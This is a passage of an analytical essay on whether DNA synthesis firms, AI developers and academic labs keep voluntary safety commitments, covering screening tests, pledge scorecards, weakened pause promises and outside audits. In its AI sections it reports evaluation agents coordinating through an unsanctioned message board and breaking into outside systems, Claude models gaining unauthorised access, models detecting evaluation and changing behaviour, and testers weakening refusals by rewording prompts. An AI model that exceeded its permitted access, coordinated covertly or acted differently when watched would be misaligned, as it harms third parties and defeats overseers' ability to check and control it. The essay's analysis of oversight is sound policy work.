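The best-known test of the companies dates from around the time the US government was tying screening to research funding. Epstein and colleagues report that three researchers, Edison, Toner and Esvelt, placed disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 were willing to supply them. Twelve of the 38 companies belonged to IGSC, and at least ten of those must have accepted, since only two companies refused in total. IGSC membership therefore gave little or no protection against this kind of order.

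IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection has some force. A supplier is supposed to treat an established laboratory differently from a stranger, so the test cannot show how many companies would have supplied an unknown buyer. But if the members followed the protocol, it was too weak to stop a disguised order from someone who could use a trusted laboratory's name. EBRC had already warned that many researchers often share one laboratory account, so a supplier may know the laboratory but not the person ordering. Esvelt was also not a disinterested tester, because he founded the SecureDNA Foundation, which promotes its own approach to screening.

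Companies' own accounts are more favourable. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was widespread. In 2024 Kane and Parker published interviews with 18 suppliers, which said they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. But the suppliers differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they evaluated it, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of standardised oversight.

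In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and several makers of screening tools found that AI could help design proteins that some of the tools failed to recognise as dangerous. After the researchers developed a fix, the tools missed only about 3 percent of the malicious test orders. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four of the repaired tools on a harder task. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

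This is a good example of an industry fixing its own weakness. Competitors worked with each other and with outside scientists, although no regulator ordered them to. But the software helps only if companies install it and act on its alarms, and the study did not measure how many do.

### From voluntary guidance to conditions of funding

Governments gave advice for more than a decade before they attached any penalty to ignoring it.

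| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 | Nobody; it advises sellers of double-stranded DNA | Nobody |
| US guidance, 2023 | Nobody; it also advises customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines | Nobody |
| US framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal funding, from April 2025 | Suppliers vouch for themselves |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Nobody |
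| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Member states, through audits and fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue |
| US policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, fully from October 2027 | A federal standards agency tests suppliers and their software |

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), a legal review, calls the 2010 guidance the first of its kind from any national government. The guidance focused on pathogens that other laws already controlled and on stretches of DNA at least 200 letters long. The 2023 revision lowered the minimum length to 50 letters, added RNA, and covered harmful sequences from organisms that no law controls.

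The 2024 framework would have been the first to carry a financial penalty, because researchers with federal grants could buy only from suppliers that followed it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide (2025) lists six duties for suppliers, the first of which was to attest, either publicly or to the customer and the funder, that they complied. The government also planned ways to test suppliers, but the agencies had produced none by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that called for them.

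The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to revise or replace the framework by August. The agencies didn't do so until 5 November 2026. Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who no longer knew which rules applied.

The new policy relies much less on suppliers' assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, verify screening software and send suppliers test orders, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Violators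 can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

Gene synthesis companies have promised stricter screening both when regulation was on the way and when it was not imminent, which suggests that fear of regulation is not their only motive. IGSC strengthened its protocol in November 2017, before the government began to review its own guidance. In May 2020 it advised members to screen a further type of product, three months before officials asked for comments on doing so. It published the third version of its protocol in September 2024, partly to match the new federal framework. It is harder to say whether members' actual screening improved, because no known test compares the same companies' screening over those years, or before and after the framework lapsed in 2025.

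### Why companies asked for a law

The federal policy does not cover privately funded customers, so suppliers that serve only those customers still have little reason to pay for screening. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that do not screen.

Companies that already screen have an interest in ending this disadvantage. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed screening bills. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in January 2026 that would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA to US customers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene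 Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would also require audits and adversarial testing. Congress had not passed it by mid-November.

Signatories that screen are asking rivals to pay for something they already pay for themselves, which makes these requests more credible than one from a company that has yet to accept any cost. Self-interest alone could still explain them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly written law could entrench large companies, which can comply more easily than small ones. Industry support also depends on who would make the rules. In 2021 the Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed a state bill that would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation. The sponsors withdrew the bill.

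The gene synthesis industry wrote its own standards in 2009, when at least one major buyer insisted on screening. Some suppliers are now asking for a law, which suggests that pressure from buyers did not spread far enough. The federal government is a much larger customer than any drug company, but its reach is also limited. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of world DNA purchases at 30 to 40 percent, and cite an estimate that the federal government funds 75 percent of American life-science research. If purchases follow funding, the federal policy covers between 22 and 30 percent of the world market, and a supplier that ignores it can still sell to everyone else. A law covering all US customers would put more pressure on foreign suppliers, but it would not reach those with no US customers.

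### Universities as customers

Universities could have pressed companies to screen, by buying only from those that did, long before the government applied such pressure. The Venter Institute's 2015 report found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA. It recommended requiring them to buy from companies that screen, which would have been unnecessary if they had all already been choosing such companies. EBRC was still recommending such a requirement in 2022.

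The clearest early action by universities came after California passed a law in August 2022 that required the California State University system, and asked the University of California, to develop guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards. The University of California issued its guidance in April 2023, two years before the federal requirement was due. This is some evidence that a university will act when a legislature only asks, though the guidance does not show what the university's laboratories bought.

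By 2010, AstraZeneca required its suppliers to screen orders. No university is known to have adopted a comparable rule on its own initiative, so there is no evidence that academics were more careful customers than companies. However, one drug company is weak evidence about the rest of its industry, and universities are less able to put pressure on suppliers because individual laboratories place their own orders, and losing one laboratory has little effect on a supplier. Many university biologists must have bought from companies that screen because those companies dominate the market. Purchasing records from before 2025 could show whether laboratories ever chose a supplier for its screening, or left one because its checks were slow.

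### What regular audits would measure

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has proposed targets that an auditor could measure. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The first target counts companies, so a few large suppliers could not meet it for the whole industry.

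An audit could also settle the dispute over the 1918 influenza test. Auditors would send every company the same mixture of harmless and worrying orders, some from established laboratories and some from customers with no clear need for them. A company that filled the worrying orders only for established laboratories would have a weakness in checking trusted customers, which is much less serious than filling them for anyone. Auditors would use the harmless orders to measure how often each company delays honest customers, because a company could otherwise pass by refusing almost everything.

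If 30 companies chosen at random all passed a test of their screening, auditors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than a tenth of the industry would fail it. They would have to repeat the test, since companies can let their standards slip when prices fall, and the IGSC does not retest its members.

Publishing each company's audit results would let customers punish careless suppliers, but it would also help criminals find them. Monrad and colleagues therefore want disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through. Auditors could publish group pass rates for members and non-members, and give each company its own result in private with a deadline for improvement. This would avoid exposing a list of weak suppliers, but it would also remove some of the market pressure that commercial self-governance depends on.

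The new US policy makes it possible to measure that pressure. NIST could test the same suppliers before and after October 2027, including some that sell only to private customers. If only the suppliers with federally funded customers improved, the threat to funding would be the most likely reason. If the suppliers with only private customers already screened just as well, concern for their reputation and fear of liability would explain more of the screening.

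## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

AI companies have promised things that are much harder to check than a DNA manufacturer's promise to screen orders, which an outsider can test by placing a suspicious order. For example, they have promised to guard a model's parameters against thieves and to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. Most of the evidence about whether they keep these promises comes from what they publish about themselves. It suggests that the leading developers have done much of what they promised when it required little of them or helped them sell their products. They have also rewritten their most demanding promise, to stop work, so that it depends on what their rivals do.

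### Four rounds of promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House:

- to have their own staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft;
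- to reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- to help people recognise AI-made sound and images;
- to report publicly on what models can and cannot do;
- to research risks to society;
- to apply AI to major social problems.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has a narrow scope. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats that the companies intend to keep their promises until regulations cover substantially the same issues, and Congress has passed no law that does so.

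At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each would decide what level of risk it considered intolerable and define it in a safety framework, to be published by the next summit in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a third pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company monitors its models during training and use, and makes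 sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outsider checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it as a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions unanswered.

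The accord partly fits the view that companies regulate themselves to avoid a law. It followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems, and its terms are general. But the threat of a federal law was weak that week. Duball reports that Trump still opposed legislation and that the Speaker of the House called consensus "elusive". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies may have signed to please the president, or because the accord required little of them.

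The newest document is even less demanding. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions of international affairs, published ten principles that grew out of a meeting between King Charles and AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among those who helped develop them. Constantin's *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they include making AI safe, honest and transparent by design, and keeping humans accountable where the stakes are highest. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they are meant to offer values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Two observers could easily disagree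 about whether a company had broken one of the principles.

| Promise | Companies | Most demanding term | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Protect unreleased weights; test models for dangers | Nobody | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first | Do not build a model whose risks stay above the company's own limit | Nobody | None |
| Companies' own frameworks, from 2023 | Most leading developers | Varies; some include a conditional pause | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Fines under California law since 2026 |
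| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Independent audit and board oversight | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors from at least 6 | Human accountability | Nobody | None |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes safety frameworks an unusual mix of self-regulation and law. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework and follow it, though each company still writes most of the rules in its own. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

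### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 proved it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

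The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 percent and Microsoft with 73 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best at identifying AI-made sound and images, where they averaged 92 percent. That average overstates their performance, because companies that made no models for generating sound or images mostly received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than the result for any other commitment. Every company published what its models could do, which also serves as advertising.

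The worst result, 17 percent, was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Half the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented arrangements for giving the government non-public information.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. If a company keeps a fraction *k* of its promises and publishes proof for a fraction *d* of those it keeps, its expected score is

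*k* × *d*.

A score of 17 percent could mean that companies take half the promised precautions and document a third of those, or that they take all of them and document a sixth. Companies have good reason to say little about security, because a full description would help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published proof for two of the three indicators on the security of model weights, so the others could probably have published more. The companies had promised to publish reports, but no other proof that they were keeping their commitments.

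The researchers also had to interpret vague language. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the results cannot show how much the pledge changed their behaviour. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would have earned the points for red-teaming without the pledge.

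Some lapses are clear without a rubric. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised the final version within three months, but took about six.

Newer scorecards find a similar spread. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received grades in the D range. A panel of experts assigned the grades, but the institute is not neutral, because it also campaigns for a slowdown in AI development. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading developers consistently report tests of their models' abilities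 but give no results for most safety benchmarks, according to the essay *the perilous state of frontier ai*. Both that finding and the 2025 study suggest that companies most readily disclose what helps to sell a model.

### How the promise to stop changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy ranked models by how dangerous they could be and specified safeguards for each level. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The policy allowed the rules to be loosened in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

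The October 2024 version extended this exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. In February 2026, a third version dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it would delay a dangerous model mainly when it believes it has a significant lead. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports, some with outside review.

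OpenAI also made its safety commitments depend partly on what its rivals do. Its *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. When OpenAI announced a new version in April 2025, it said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little if only one company adopts them.

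In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but it counted a risk only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise therefore wouldn't apply if a competitor's model could already do the same harm.

The companies argue that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

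Whether the argument works depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a separate hazard at each company. Suppose that each unguarded model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in this way, and that the chances are independent. Two such models have a

1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup> = 9.75 percent

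chance of causing at least one disaster, almost twice the risk from one. A rival's recklessness is therefore a much better excuse for relaxing safeguards against misuse than for relaxing safeguards against a company's own model.

Those who think self-governance needs the state predicted that companies would abandon their most burdensome promises first once the threat of a law receded. The loss of the unconditional pause commitment fits this prediction, since the federal government had turned against regulating AI by 2025, but competition explains it equally well. California's new law may also have contributed, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise only what it is sure to do.

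### What outside reviewers found

The frameworks are more credible if outsiders check them. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI operating beyond their developers' control. All four companies volunteered for the exercise, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls a pilot.

In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, a failure known as misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling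 out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A critical review that appears when the company could have vetoed it is good evidence that the company tolerated criticism on that occasion. A favourable review would have been much weaker evidence, because readers could not know whether the company had suppressed others.

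METR had far more access for its next review, in November, which covered the risk that AI might speed up its own development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August report had also updated the company's threshold for automated AI research, which shows that even with a good auditor, a company can still change the threshold it has to respect.

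Anthropic's report disclosed several embarrassing lapses. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has headings on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and grading that put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. A company that discloses lapses can look worse than one that never searched for them, so a scorecard that counted admitted failures would penalise companies for candour.

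Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the law would not accept an accountant with comparable ties as an independent auditor. The October review answers the charge that METR will not criticise Anthropic, but it does not answer the point about authority, because METR could call the report inadequate but could not require a better one.

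*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change how they behave. This would be a problem even for an auditor with real authority and full access to a model's weights and training records.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, a kind of test that companies had promised the White House in 2023 they would run. METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The 2023 commitments aimed chiefly to make products safe before release. A company could keep them all and still cause this incident, because the danger arose during testing.

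The break-in prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. A misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. A second search, starting from 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. Meta also reported an incident from its testing.

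This is some of the best evidence that outside evaluators improve compliance, since Anthropic found the fourth case only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. It also shows that the companies had been monitoring poorly. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months at the developer that ranked second for keeping its promises.

Few of OpenAI's customers seem to have punished it, contrary to what the commercial view of self-governance predicts, since by September demand for its newest model was straining its computers. OpenAI did pause some of its work, partly under pressure from employees, but the strongest outside sanctions have come through the courts. A class action accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, Duball reports. On 16 November California also sued, alleging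 that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Neither case depends on a voluntary pledge, but if the plaintiffs win, insurers and investors will have a financial reason to ask whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic had already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus.

### Access sellers, open weights and Chinese developers

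Companies that host their own models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can still act on their safety commitments after release. They can monitor for misuse, add safeguards quickly or withdraw a model. A developer that releases open weights has to meet its commitments beforehand, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. An open-weight developer that takes its safety framework seriously therefore faces a stricter test than a company that hosts its models under the same framework.

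The 2025 scores do not show that releasing model weights makes companies more likely to break their commitments. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, scored 67 percent, the same as Amazon. Meta's zero for protecting weights is hard to interpret because the commitment covers only unreleased weights. Companies that publish weights also vary in how open they are about their conduct. Stanford's 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked IBM well above every other developer but found Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba quite opaque, though all four release open weights.

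Chinese developers are harder to judge because none signed the White House commitments, though Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the ones made at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate safety commitments through an industry alliance, including red-teaming and data protection. Scholars have not scored these as closely as the American commitments. Chinese developers' low grades in the *AI Safety Index* could reflect weaker precautions or less disclosure. Most leading Chinese developers also release open weights and have less computing power than their American rivals, so the effect of being Chinese can't be separated from these differences using the grades alone. Chinese law requires security reviews before companies offer chatbots to the public, though officials have concentrated on political and social content.

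### Size, customers, law and founders

Company size explains the scores poorly. Apple, then one of the largest companies in the world, scored lowest, while Anthropic, then far smaller than Amazon or Meta, scored higher than both. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, predicted scores much better. The six members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories did better than later ones. Inflection, the only one of those seven outside the forum, scored 37 percent, which suggests that signing early mattered less than membership. But the forum's members build the most powerful models, and the White House wrote its commitments with such companies in mind.

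Customer demand helps explain why companies keep some promises and not others, but it is less useful for explaining why some companies keep more promises than others. Buyers want to know what a model can do, so every company reported its models' capabilities. Buyers cannot easily see whether thieves could copy a model's weights. Large business customers could demand an audit, as AstraZeneca demanded screening from its DNA suppliers, but no customer is known to have imposed a comparable safety standard on the leading AI developers.

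Differences in law cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, since both had their headquarters in California and faced much the same rules, though law could still raise the minimum standard for all companies. Anthropic's record is consistent with the beliefs of its founders, who left OpenAI partly to put more emphasis on safety. But founders' beliefs don't explain xAI's record well, because Musk had warned about dangerous AI for a decade and signed the 2023 call for a pause. Anthropic also gave up its unconditional promise to pause despite its founders' beliefs.

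The six signatories of the September accord have promised to hire outside auditors and to meet regularly to set standards. The most useful new evidence would come from auditors running the same tests at all six companies and publishing the results, because researchers would no longer have to infer what the companies do from what they disclose. For example, auditors could try to copy a set of decoy weights, or check whether staff had ever released a model before finishing the tests that the framework required.

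California's law requires developers of very large models to publish and follow a framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Researchers could isolate the effect of legal penalties by comparing a company's conduct before and after it crossed that threshold, although few companies are near it. Sales contracts would show whether any large customer asked OpenAI for stronger safeguards after July 2026, or left when it did not get them.

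Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 helps test how much a company's safety commitments depend on its founders' beliefs, because the same people still run the company but now answer to public shareholders. METR reviewed Anthropic's safety case just before the listing. If later reviews find that Anthropic has weakened costly safeguards while private rivals have kept theirs, shareholders' influence would be a more likely cause than an industry-wide race. If Anthropic keeps those safeguards through a year in which it loses customers to a less careful rival, its founders' beliefs will deserve more of the credit.

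## Safety norms among academic and independent AI developers

University laboratories, non-profit institutes and hobbyists also build AI models, some of which could help someone do serious harm. These developers have no customers waiting for a model, so they usually have less to gain than a company from releasing a dangerous one, which should make it easier for them to be cautious. But a professor with four students has no security team and nobody whose job is to test a model for misuse, and scientists expect one another to share their code and data. It is therefore unclear whether academics will adopt safety norms more readily than companies do.

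### The protein designers' pledge

The best evidence comes from biology. Biological AI models learn from data such as protein structures and genetic sequences, and scientists use them to design medicines, vaccines and enzymes. A few could also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Most of the published models come from universities, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI.

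In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety that led to a pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had joined at the launch in March 2024. By April 2025 the list had grown to 186 names, including the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the geneticist George Church. Roughly a quarter of the signatories listed a company affiliation, such as Merck, Google DeepMind or Ginkgo Bioworks.

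Signatories promise to look for risks in their software, to resolve any serious ones before release, and to limit access to a model if they cannot. They also promise to report worrying research and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. As far as anyone knows, no university had adopted such a purchasing rule on its own initiative when the scientists made this promise.

The pledge leaves signatories to carry out its ten commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", and nobody checks whether they do. UW Medicine notes that a signature does not imply the support of the signatory's institution. *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), a policy from the drug developer Generate:Biomedicines, mentions that several of the company's senior staff signed as individuals, which does not bind the company. Protein designers, like the scientific communities Maurer studied, have nobody who can bind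 the whole field.

Some people in the field followed up. Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein software together, held two meetings on biosecurity, surveyed its members, and used the results to advise the US government (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another signatory, tested the screening software that DNA suppliers use; improving such software is one of the ten commitments. But there is no public record of how many of the 186 signatories test their own models or ask where their DNA comes from.

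### How many biological models have safeguards

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 biological models had any safeguard, such as filtered training data, refusal of dangerous requests or control over who could use the model. A 2026 survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024 found safeguards in 3.2 percent.

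Companies' general-purpose models account for most of that figure. Among frontier language models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other biological models. These percentages imply about 21 of 22 language models and 17 of the remaining 1,174.

The gap is enormous, but it exaggerates the difference in conduct. Many biological models probably need no safeguard because they do things like predict whether a molecule will bind to a particular protein. Researchers who publish a model's code cannot filter requests as a company hosting a chatbot can. Epoch AI used AI to extract most of its data from papers. Its staff checked every safeguard they reported but fully reviewed only 72 models by hand, so any errors probably make safeguards look rarer than they are. Most importantly, Epoch AI did not report separate rates for universities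 and companies among the 1,174 specialised models.

The lack of risk assessments is harder to excuse, because a developer who thinks a model is harmless could explain why in a paragraph. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60 percent of those were frontier language models, which leaves about a dozen specialised models.

A few developers have left some viral data out of training, which probably makes their models less useful to honest virologists. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, excluded certain viral sequences from the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA. The company EvolutionaryScale did the same for the open-weight version of its protein model, ESM3. People from both organisations signed the pledge, though this does not show that the pledge caused the decisions. Excluding the data offers limited protection when the weights are public,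 since anyone with the missing data can train the model further and restore the ability.

### What the large companies do about biological misuse

Large companies take more precautions, partly because they can keep a model under their own control. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, which records the precautions taken by developers of biological tools, lists AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Its users must log in to a secure server, and the developers consulted experts and tested the model for dual-use risks.

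Developers of frontier language models also pay for outside tests. The biosecurity group SecureBio examined early versions of an OpenAI model and found that it consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give detailed practical help. However, testers could weaken the refusals by rewording their prompts, and they did not systematically test the safeguards against a determined attacker.

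Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, credit several AI companies with adding restrictions when they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. But they say the industry has "often stopped short" of restricting its own commercially valuable models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the tests behind these decisions show such dangers to be plausible but provide no strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon. It still considers Anthropic's stricter precautions largely justified.

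Companies' AI agents can also make academic models more dangerous. Specialised biological tools have usually required training to use, which gave some protection against misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents can already choose and operate several such tools, so a user may need less expertise. If a laboratory released a model in 2024 on the assumption that only specialists could run it, that assumption may have been right at the time but no longer hold in 2026, and the laboratory cannot recall the copies.

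### The NeurIPS experiment

AI conferences allow a fairer comparison because academics and company researchers submit papers under the same rules. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers and found that about 10 percent effectively opted out of the ethics statement, for instance by writing only "Not applicable". The rate was 11 percent for papers written only by academics and 7 percent for those written only by company researchers. Chance could explain this difference, because only 122 papers came entirely from companies, and eight of them opted out, compared with about 13 expected at the academic rate. The subject of the paper mattered far more, with 25 percent of theoretical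 papers opting out but only 2 percent of papers on applications.

Most of the statements were short, with a median length of 138 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Some of that paper's co-authors worked mainly on analysing such issues, whereas few university groups could spare anyone to do so.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements. Some authors thought carefully about surveillance, job losses or biased data. Others listed only benefits, and one group wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". The paper also cites a small survey in which researchers called writing the statements a burden, though most had spent less than two hours on it.

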